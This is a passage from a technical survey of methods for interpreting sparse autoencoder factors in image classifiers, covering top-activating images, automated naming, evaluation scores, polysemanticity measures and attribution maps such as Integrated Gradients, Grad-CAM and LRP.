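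Many people stop after the second step, but Parekh and colleagues point out that the top photographs alone do not show which feature the factor responds to. An overlay narrows this down to a region, but only roughly, because the value in one cell can depend on pixels well outside the corresponding square of the photograph.

The images usually come from the training set or from held-out images of the same kind. In either case, it helps to keep some back to test hypotheses about the factor, because a hypothesis will naturally fit the images that suggested it. Parekh and colleagues also sort images within individual classes, which shows what else activates the factor when one species dominates the overall top images.

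The case for the fourth step comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They took ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and set its internal channels to zero one at a time. For every image in the ImageNet validation set, they measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss, and combined the two into a single effect. They then asked what share of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

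| Images included | Share of all images | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images matter about nine times as much as average images, but they still account for almost none of what the channel does. MILAN, a well-known tool for describing neurons, examines 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect, another such tool, uses 100.

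These figures for ordinary channels may be too pessimistic for sparse factors. Setting a factor to zero changes nothing on images where it is already zero, so its whole effect comes from the images that activate it. How much sparsity helps varies a lot between models. In the counts by Alshami and colleagues, about 6,500 of CFM's factors activate at least once on CUB and about 95 are active per photograph, so the average one is active on roughly 1.5% of photographs. Only about 1,260 of DN-CBM's factors ever activate on CUB, but 615 are active per photograph, so the average one is active on about half of all photographs and its top 15 are a small sample of them.

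Lower activations can also have a different meaning from high ones. Oikarinen and Weng found a channel in ResNet-50 that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow detector. Another channel responds to birds throughout its range, but the type of bird varies with the activation level. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a neuron's activations for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution and the means differ between concepts. It proposes assigning each concept to a range of activations around that concept's mean, with a width set by the standard deviation, instead of to the whole neuron.

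To cover the range of activations, one can divide the non-zero values into bands, draw a few images at random from each, and add some images on which the factor is zero. The middle bands are often harder to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng cite earlier work in which people could interpret the very highest activations but struggled with the rest.

Near misses are the most informative images. Suppose the top photographs for factor 17 from the blackbird example all show yellow-headed blackbirds on reeds. Useful near misses would be red-winged blackbirds on reeds and yellow-headed blackbirds on a lawn. If the factor's activation is low on the first group and high on the second, reeds are neither sufficient nor necessary for a high activation. Random sampling rarely produces such images, so one has to find them using class labels, attribute labels or text search.

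### How top images mislead

Sorting images by activation shows only what a factor is associated with. If several properties always appear together in the dataset, collecting more images from it won't show which of them the factor responds to. Near misses, which have some of these properties but not others, can help, but if the dataset contains none, someone has to edit an image or take a new photograph.

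The top images for a polysemantic factor may show only one of its meanings. If reeds produce activations up to 8 and car grilles only up to 5, reeds will fill all the top places in a dataset that contains enough of them. The images will look consistent, and nothing in them will suggest that the factor also responds to car grilles.

The result also depends on the dataset searched. On CUB, which contains only birds, a factor that responds to any striped texture will look like a factor for striped feathers. Researchers gave an early demonstration of this problem in 2021 with the language model BERT and called it an "interpretability illusion". Individual neurons and linear combinations of neurons seemed to encode a single, simple concept but in fact encoded something far more complex. The researchers traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and to the narrow range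 of possible sentences that common text collections cover. They recommended testing each hypothesis on several datasets. The same advice applies to images, and for a bird classifier it means including photographs of things that are not birds.

### Turning images into a name

When there are thousands of factors, people often use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, to name them. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) describe a typical method in *Concepts from Representations*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the image features of CLIP, a network that places images and text in a shared space. For each factor, they ask a vision-language model to look at the images with the highest activations and describe the features in each one that help identify its category. A language model then summarises the descriptions into candidate names. A language model also scores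 the candidates, giving high marks only to names of features that are visible in an image, help distinguish the classes and aren't shortcuts such as the background, and the researchers discard names with low scores.

This is a sensible way to build a list of good concepts but a risky way to find out what a factor responds to. If factor 17 responds to reeds, "reeds" is the correct name, but the filter would remove it for describing the background. The first prompt has a similar bias because it is limited to features that identify the category. The final classifier does not reveal these errors, since it represents each image as a weighted sum of the names' text embeddings and no longer uses the original factors. Its accuracy on CUB, 84.8% against 84.5% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features, suggests that the list of names is useful but does not show whether each name fits its factor.

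A more direct check is whether someone who knows only the name can predict the factor's activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted this test from language models to images. The researchers divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every patch. For each factor, a language model read the patch captions and activations from five top images and proposed a name. It then received the patch captions from five other top images and five random ones, and used the name to predict each patch's activation. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

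Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one combination, shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry relevant information. But they also lose information, and many of the resulting names were generic. A low score could mean that the factor is hard to interpret, that the captions left out the relevant detail, or that the language model guessed badly. Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the scores with those of human participants and found a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but they used only 14 images and two factors.

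A single phrase cannot describe a factor whose meaning changes with its activation. Oikarinen and Weng therefore explain a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts. For the snow channel, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They fit the weights on images from the whole activation range, first with a sparse linear model and then with a search that adds one concept at a time. The search stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept brings too little improvement. A second model estimates the probability that each concept is in a new image, and the weighted sum of those probabilities is the predicted activation. The longer description is harder to read, but it can include the dogs as well as the snow.

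### Checking the scores for names

A score for names is useful only if it is higher for the right name than for a wrong one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scores from the literature and found that most do not meet this condition reliably. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that is active on images of two dogs and a cat but not on images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so its correct name is "pet".

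| Name | Recall: share of active images that fit the name | Precision: share of fitting images that are active | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a factor is active on images of pets, here dogs and cats. "Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, because every active image fits both names. "Pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same precision, because every image that fits any of these names is active. Intersection over union, the number of images that are both active and fit the name divided by the number that are active, fit the name, or both, is highest for "pet". A very common check is to show people the factor's top images and ask whether the name fits. This measures only recall, so a name that is much too broad can get a perfect score.

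Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. The missing-labels test starts with the correct name and removes its label from a random half of the images that carry it, which imitates a name that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many carry it, which imitates a name that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. They ran the tests on vision and language models and on simulated neurons. A score passed only if it fell for more than 90% of neurons in every version. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall, precision, accuracy and AUC (the area under the ROC curve) failed.

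Most failures occur because the factor is rarely active. Suppose a factor is active on 100 of 50,000 images, and a name fits those 100 plus another 100 on which the factor is inactive. The name is wrong for half the images it fits, and its intersection over union is 0.5. But its accuracy is 99.8%, because it correctly predicts whether the factor is active on 49,900 of the 50,000 images. Sparse autoencoders are especially prone to this problem because they are designed to produce factors that activate rarely.

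Even a good score can mislead if the images are sampled poorly. To save effort, researchers often compute correlation on a mix of top and random images. In the example, 25 random images would include none of the 100 wrongly labelled ones about 95% of the time, so the name would usually look perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlation passed the extra-labels test with uniform sampling but failed it with top-and-random sampling. Correlation also did worse with top-and-random sampling on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output for a particular class. They measured how well each score ranked correct names above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation achieved 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with top-and-random sampling, while recall achieved 0.67.

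Chiaburu and colleagues use top-and-random sampling, so their scores may be too high for broad names. The problem is probably milder for them because they predict each patch separately, and even a top image contains patches on which the factor is low. It is still a concern because many of their names were quite generic.

Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement. Even a name that describes the activations well can be of little use for changing the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used explanations written by GPT-4 to choose which neurons of a language model to modify. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random.

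### Measuring whether a factor has several meanings

If a factor has several meanings, a name for one of them is too narrow, so it would help to detect such factors automatically. Alshami and colleagues compared two scores that are supposed to do this. Both begin with the 15 top images for a factor and an attribution map for each image. (*CBM-Bench* also measures how well such maps match the parts that people marked.)

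The Concept Polysemantic Entropy score (CPE) relies on language. A vision-language model describes the highlighted region of each image in short phrases, and similar phrases are grouped together. If q_a is the share of descriptions in group a, and there are m groups, the score is

CPE = −(1 / log m) × Σ q_a log q_a

A higher value means more varied descriptions, and therefore a more polysemantic factor.

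Alshami and colleagues introduced the Visual Polysemanticity Score (VPS), which does not use words. It represents each highlighted region by a feature vector from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and groups the 15 vectors into two to six clusters. A silhouette score measures how much closer each vector is to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. If the best clustering scores above a chosen threshold, the factor counts as polysemantic. A model's VPS is the fraction of its factors that count as polysemantic.

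All five models that Alshami and colleagues tested are highly polysemantic by CPE. CFM and MSAE are among the worst by that score but the least polysemantic by VPS. Both use Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine.

Alshami and colleagues prefer VPS because it agrees with their own user study and with earlier user studies of these models. In their study, 45 people judged 60 factors, and the judgments had a correlation of 0.51 with VPS and 0.18 with CPE. This favours VPS, but the study did not establish that the difference between the two correlations is statistically significant. The reported p-values are also puzzling, because the larger correlation's p-value of 0.023 would fit about 20 data points, while the smaller one's p-value of 0.002 would fit about 300. The two correlations may therefore not be directly comparable.

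CPE has clear weaknesses, since a phrase such as "wing" can cover regions that look quite different, and the result depends on the cutoff chosen for the attribution map. VPS can wrongly count a factor as having a single meaning. It does so when the silhouette score is low, which happens when all 15 regions look alike but can also happen when they are so varied that they form no clusters.

Results on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, suggest that this may matter. At a threshold of 0.10, VPS labelled 38% of the factors in a model called D-CBM as polysemantic, and 39% of those in MSAE. But the average similarity between the regions that activate a factor was only 0.19 for D-CBM, compared with 0.35 for MSAE. Reporting that similarity alongside VPS is safer. Neither VPS nor CPE can detect a second meaning that appears only at lower activations, as with the snow channel, because both use only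 the top 15 images.

### Comparing autoencoder factors with human annotations

Annotated datasets allow a stricter test, because one can check whether a factor is active on the images that people labeled with a particular attribute. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to autoencoders trained on CLIP and DINOv2 features, using the attribute labels in CUB and the object labels in COCO. It covers four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 factors.

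They treat a factor as on or off and compare it with each attribute using F1. Since an autoencoder may split one attribute across several factors, they also match attributes to small groups. For example, "striped belly" might be divided between a factor for stripes and a factor for bellies. Their procedure picks the factor that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images it covers, and then picks the one that best matches the remaining images. It stops after three factors or when adding another no longer improves F1. These groups matched the annotations better than single factors did for all four types of autoencoder.

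A larger dictionary has more chances to match an attribute by luck, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Even the best autoencoders scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same image features, so the features contained more information about the attributes than the autoencoders had isolated in individual factors.

A factor can still match a concept because it responds to something else that often appears in the same images. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In the bird pairs, one attribute changes, such as the breast pattern going from solid to spotted, and in the COCO pairs, one type of object is removed. They then checked whether the matched factors switched on or off as expected.

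Suppose in 100 bird pairs, the factors for "spotted breast" switch on in 30 and off in 10, an average change of +0.20. The factors for "solid breast" switch off in 25 and on in 10, an average change of −0.15. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score (TAPAScore) is the first average minus the second, which is 0.35 in this example. A perfect score is 2.

The two tests often disagreed. For TopK autoencoders, a common type, the match with the CUB annotations improved as the dictionary grew, peaking at 2,048 factors, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the tests diverged similarly at large dictionary sizes for most types of autoencoder. The extra factors evidently correlated better with the attributes without responding properly to the attributes themselves. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, although the best size depends on the dataset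 and the type of autoencoder.

They also checked whether popular interpretability measures can distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one. The Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a factor's strongly activating images are to one another, barely changed when they replaced the trained autoencoder with an untrained one or with random activations. Their own matching score dropped clearly, and the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero.

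This may help explain why Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between the Monosemanticity Score and their own naming score. The combination with the highest Monosemanticity Score, 0.106, had a naming score of only 0.16, while the one with the highest naming score, 0.43, had a Monosemanticity Score of 0.001. They conclude that no single measure is sufficient. That seems right, but a measure that gives random activations a similar score to trained factors deserves little weight.

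Comparing factors with annotations can only identify concepts that someone has annotated. CUB's attributes describe birds, so a factor that responds cleanly to reeds has no correct label, and will look either uninterpretable or like whichever bird attribute most often appears among reeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) covers a wider range of concepts, including 397 types of scene, 47 textures and 7 facial emotions. For each category, it uses 50 training images to select the one or five factors that best separate the category from everything else, then measures how well they detect it in new images. Broader labels make it less likely that a clear factor will go unrecognised, but a factor can still respond to something nobody annotated.

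## Computing an attribution map for one factor

Researchers developed most attribution methods to explain class scores, but the methods also work for factors because a factor's activation, like a class score, is a number that the network computes from the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) point out in *Grad-CAM* that their method can visualise "any activation in a deep network". To explain factor j, one runs the image through the encoder and applies the method to c_j(x) instead of a class score. This computation does not use the head, so the map does not show how the factor affects the prediction.

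The methods do not all measure the same thing. A toy factor with two inputs makes the differences easy to see:

c(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Let x₁ be how yellow a bird's head is and x₂ how black its wings are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The activation is 1 for a bird with a fully yellow head and fully black wings, and 0 if either feature is missing. It is not obvious how much of the 1 to credit to the head.

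### Gradient maps

The simplest map is the gradient, the rate at which the activation changes with each pixel:

M_i(x) = ∂c(x)/∂x_i

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to highlight the areas of an image that matter for a class. Computing a map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each value measures how sensitive the activation is to a pixel. A large value means that a tiny change to the pixel would noticeably change the activation, but it does not necessarily mean that the pixel supplied much of the activation.

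Displaying gradients as an image requires choosing whether to keep their signs and whether to cap extreme values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer maps than signed ones on ImageNet photographs. They think this is probably because the sign depends on context, since the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. But absolute values hide whether a pixel raises or lowers the activation. A few pixels usually have extreme gradients, which can make the rest of the map look almost black unless one caps them, for example at the 99th percentile.

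A more serious problem arises where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the entire output. A factor that ends in a sigmoid has this problem on its top-activating images. A factor that ends in a ReLU has a gradient of zero for every pixel whenever it is inactive. Taking the gradient of the value before the sigmoid or ReLU avoids both problems, though flat regions can also occur earlier in the network.

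A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, giving x_i × ∂c/∂x_i, much as multiplying a factor's activation by its weight gives its contribution. If black is encoded as 0, black pixels always score zero, so a map for a "black wings" factor would leave out the wings. Many networks first subtract an average colour from each image, and then pixels of that colour score zero instead. Multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which can make the map look sharper without making it more accurate.

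SmoothGrad deals with another weakness, the speckled appearance of gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's gradient can change a lot between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore average the gradients over n noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* suggests setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little improvement beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, a map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

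At (0.45, 0.45) the toy factor is inactive and both gradients are 0, while at (0.55, 0.55) both are 1. Averaging the gradients using SmoothGrad with σ = 0.15 gives about 0.32 at the first point and 0.68 at the second, so a small change in the image no longer switches the attributions between 0 and 1.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 random images, because nobody knows the correct map for a real photograph. They found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradient maps. But they acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might affect the network's output, in which case smoothing would hide relevant pixels.

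### Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, explains the difference between the activation on the image x and the activation on a reference input x′, called the baseline. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far that pixel moved:

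IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂c(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores add up to c(x) − c(x′), a property called completeness. The path includes the part where the function is still rising, which also solves the problem with flat regions.

For the toy factor at (1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0), a bird with neither feature. The factor's value at each point (α, α) on the path is max(0, 2α − 1). Both gradients are 0 for the first half of the path, where the factor is inactive, and 1 for the second half. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, and since each input changes by 1, each receives an attribution of 0.5.

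If the baseline is instead (1, 0), a bird with a yellow head but no black on its wings, the points on the path are (1, α). The factor's value is α, and both gradients are 1 along the whole path. The first input does not change, so its attribution is (1 − 1) × 1 = 0. The second input's attribution is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1.

Both results sum to 1, the correct difference in each case, but the first splits the credit equally and the second assigns it all to the wings. Both are correct because they use different baselines. The first explains why the activation is higher than for a bird with neither feature, and the second explains why it is higher than for a bird with only the yellow head. A reader therefore needs to know the baseline to interpret a map.

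Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, and they use a black image for object recognition. A black image is not always suitable for a learned factor, because a factor that responds to dark areas may be highly active on it, so it helps to check that activation first. Black wing pixels also receive a score of exactly zero, even if the factor depends on them, because they match the baseline. One alternative is to average the scores over several random baselines. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores sum to the activation minus the mean activation on the baselines.

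An explicit baseline is still better than multiplying by the input, which gives results that depend on which colour is encoded as zero. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates the advantage with temperatures, where converting a model, its input and its baseline from Fahrenheit to Celsius leaves the scores unchanged.

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the sum every time. With five points on the toy factor's path from (0, 0), the gradient is 1 at three of them, so each input receives 0.6. The sum of 1.2 shows that five points are too few.

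The straight path that Integrated Gradients takes from baseline to input is also a choice, and it affects the attributions. Suppose a factor computes min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole activation of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders, attributes 0.5 to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

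### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map of regions instead of scoring individual pixels. It uses the feature maps A¹, A², … of a convolutional layer, each of which is a grid showing how strongly one channel responds at each position. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the factor's activation with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each map, which gives one weight α_k per channel.
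3. Add up the feature maps using these weights, and set negative totals to zero: map = ReLU(Σ α_k Aᵏ).

Computing the map takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. In the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer gives a 14 × 14 map, which is then enlarged to the size of the photograph. Earlier layers give finer maps, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that these were worse at separating one class from another.

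The second step loses information. If a channel raises the activation on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, its average weight is zero and it disappears from the map. Variants such as HiResCAM and LayerCAM, which *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) describes, avoid this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient. The third step removes negative evidence, so the map cannot show what lowers a factor's activation.

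Grad-CAM adds no information for some factors. If the encoder computes the factor as a weighted sum of the feature maps, averaged over all positions, then each α_k is proportional to the factor's weight for that channel. The result is the factor's spatial map with the negative cells set to zero, which one could have displayed directly.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the factor's activation, treats it as an amount of "relevance", and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the basic rule. If input i contributes z_ij = a_i w_ij to unit j, and z_j is the sum of these contributions,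 then

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

For example, suppose a unit has a value of 3, made up of contributions of 2 and 1, and receives a relevance of 6. It passes 4 to the first input and 2 to the second. No relevance is lost, so the total stays constant from layer to layer.

The basic LRP rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 3.0 and −2.9, their sum z_j is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into 30 and −29. ε-LRP limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator. Practitioners often use different rules for different layers, and choosing these rules is the main decision in LRP. The computation takes only about one forward and one backward pass.

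*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) notes that basic LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves conditions under which gradient times input, ε-LRP, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT are exactly or approximately equivalent. If several of these methods highlight the same region, their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

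Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients depend only on the function, so they are the same for both networks. The objection matters more when the aim is to explain how the factor depends on the image than when it is to explain how a particular network computes the factor's value.

Achtibat and colleagues' extension, concept relevance propagation (CRP), starts from a class score instead. During the backward pass, it sets the relevance of all other channels in the chosen layer to zero, so relevance reaches the pixels only through the channel of interest. The resulting map shows which pixels contribute to the class score through that channel, and the sum of its values measures the channel's importance for the class. CRP still needs only one backward pass.

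An ordinary LRP map for a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, highlighted the bird's head but did not show whether colour or shape mattered, or how the head compared with the feathers. With CRP, Achtibat and colleagues separated out channels that they interpreted as "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots", and found that the dotted texture on the body mattered most. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP to DNA to find which bases contribute to a prediction for a given cell type through a particular unit.

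In a concept-based classifier with a linear head and one number per factor, starting from the class makes little difference. The relevance that reaches a factor is its contribution, so the CRP map is the factor's own map multiplied by its weight. Factor 17 in the blackbird example has a weight of 1.5, so every score would be 1.5 times as large. A negative weight would flip the signs. The two maps differ in pattern only when nonlinear layers lie between the factor and the class score.

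### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how far the activation drops:

drop = c(x) − c(x with the region covered)

Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how much the factor's activation drops at each position. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the method with a grey square and applied it to both individual feature maps and class scores. The method doesn't require gradients or access to the weights, but it needs a forward pass for every position. For a 224 × 224 image, moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 16 pixels takes 169 passes. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM produced very similar maps with far less computation.

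The size of the square determines what the map can show, since a small square may never hide a whole wing and a large one also hides the wing's surroundings. The fill also affects the map. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that fills the square with random pixel values instead of grey. Any fill produces an unnatural image, so an activation may fall because the covered photograph is unlike the network's training images, or rise because the factor responds to the edges of the square.

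Some versions of occlusion report a relative drop. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) divides the drop by the original output and then rescales the map to sum to 1. Both steps are risky for sparse factors. The division fails when the original activation is zero, and the rescaling makes a map look equally strong whether occlusion barely changed the activation or eliminated it.

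Unlike the other methods, occlusion measures the effect of an actual change to the image, but only for one region at a time. Covering either input of the toy factor reduces its activation from 1 to 0, so each input gets a score of 1, and the scores sum to twice the activation. If a factor instead computes max(x₁, x₂), covering one input at (1, 1) has no effect because the other keeps the activation at 1, so both inputs get a score of 0. A factor for black wings could behave like this on a photograph that shows both wings.

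The table gives the results for the toy factor at (1, 1). It leaves out Grad-CAM, which needs a spatial layer.

| Method | Typical cost | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 | 1 | no meaning |
| Gradient × input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.15) | about 50 of each | about 1 | about 1 | no meaning |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 20–300 of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
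| Integrated Gradients from (1, 0) | 20–300 of each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 | 1 | 2, with −1 for the constant |
| Occlusion, covering with 0 | 1 forward pass per position | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Why an activation overlay is not an attribution map

Many papers show an overlay of the factor's activations instead of an attribution map. The overlay roughly indicates the relevant region in a convolutional network, where each cell depends mainly on nearby pixels, but it can be badly misleading in a vision transformer.

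A vision transformer divides the image into patches and represents each one by a vector, called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. After several layers, the token for a patch of empty floor may carry information about an object across the image. If a sparse autoencoder factor is active on that token, an overlay will highlight the floor.

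Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied how often this happens. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP vision transformer. For each factor, they traced the highest token activation back to the input patches, using a version of LRP adapted to self-attention. One factor, which they called "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Han and colleagues concluded that the factor requires both the pills and a frowning face.

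A test of the maps started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of importance. Patches chosen by attribution restored the factor's activation faster than patches chosen by the overlay. The adapted LRP did best, ahead of Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and KernelSHAP, which covers random sets of patches. Attribution brought a modest improvement even for factors whose overlays looked sensible.

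Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 factors in each layer by hand, looking for ones whose most active patches were in a different place from the patches that caused the activation. These were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, at about 14%, so most overlays were not grossly wrong even there. The percentage is approximate because it comes from subjective judgments of 100 factors. An overlay alone doesn't show whether its factor is affected.

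Transformers often include a class token, an extra token that summarises the whole image, and factors learned on this token have no location to overlay. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to link autoencoder factors on the class token to factors on the patches, which do have locations. It also cautions that activation patterns show where the evidence is but not which aspect of it a factor encodes. Attribution maps have the same limit, so a map that highlights a wing does not show whether the factor responds to the wing's colour, shape or texture.

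In concept bottleneck models built on CLIP, a concept's value is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector for the concept's name. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, split this value exactly into a sum with one term for each layer, attention head and token, plus a remainder. Adding up each token's terms gives a map of the image. The terms show which token delivered the information, but they don't identify the pixels it came from. Kazmierczak and colleagues also filter out tokens with unusually large vectors, because these tend to store information about the whole image and their positions mean little.

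### Choosing what to attribute

In a transformer, a factor has a value on every token, so an attribution map can explain the value on one token, the maximum or the average. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) shows that this choice affects how well the map matches the region people marked.

Goldberg and colleagues represented each concept by a direction in the model's feature space and measured how strongly each token aligned with it. These scores were noisy. In one set of tests, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens on a concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one very high-scoring token, which they call a SuperActivator.

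The usual target for attribution is the concept's direction, which is the same for every image. Goldberg and colleagues replaced it with the average vector of the SuperActivators in each image. They compared the two targets using nine attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, to explain the average similarity between the image's tokens and the target. On COCO photographs, the maps for the shared direction had F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.49 against human-drawn outlines. The image-specific target matched or improved on the shared direction's score for all nine methods. In one photograph of a person in a kitchen, the map for the shared direction also highlighted jars and pans, while the map for the image-specific target was concentrated on the person.

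This is good evidence that the target matters. However, the new maps explain a different number, similarity to the strongest evidence in one image, so the evidence does not show that they explain the original factor better. Goldberg and colleagues also report better results when they added or removed the highlighted tokens, but they describe this test as tracking the target's own value. If each map was scored on its own target, the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

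The method is also harder to apply to learned factors, because Goldberg and colleagues used concept labels to choose the threshold for a SuperActivator. The method may be less necessary for sparse autoencoder factors. Changing how much of the upper range of their activations counted made little difference to detecting whether a concept was present, probably because training already makes their activations sparse.

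### Models that compute their own maps

A model can be designed so that the map is part of its computation, rather than the result of an attribution method applied afterwards. *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes its transformer for medical images as self-attributing, but the model does not work this way. The classifier is trained and frozen first, and then a separate module is trained to match output patches to input patches. Errors in that module would not affect the classifier's predictions, and the paper calls its maps approximate.

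*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the maps as part of the prediction. The model computes a spatial map for each concept as a weighted sum of the image features at each position. It combines the maps with a summary of the whole image to produce the concept values, and a linear head predicts the class from these values. A class map is the sum of the concept maps, weighted by the head. Training penalises errors in the concepts and classes, as well as maps that are too spread out. The model needs a list of labelled concepts, so it does not directly solve the problem for learned factors.

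Zhang and colleagues tested SL-CBM on RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 images with human outlines for 18 attributes. They compared it with CSS, an earlier model whose maps they produced with Grad-CAM. SL-CBM's maps overlapped slightly less with the outlines, with an intersection over union of 16.2% against 17.1% for CSS. SL-CBM did better, at 44.6% against 39.3%, on a modified score that divides the overlap by the area of the map alone. That score favours small maps, since a map with a single highlighted pixel inside the outline would get 100%. The results suggest that SL-CBM's maps contain less irrelevant area, but not that they cover the concepts better.

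The maps affect the prediction by design, but they may not fully account for it. Each concept value also depends on a summary of the whole image, so information can bypass the map. When the model uses a transformer, as in the main tests, the positions on the map are tokens that have already exchanged information, so the maps can mislead in the same way as overlays.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger guarantee that applies to learned factors. Its model inserts a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and passes only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. Every class score is then an exact sum of factor contributions, and every factor's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions.

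The exact sums are possible because the classifier consists of B-cos layers. For a weight vector w of length 1 and an input x, a B-cos unit computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

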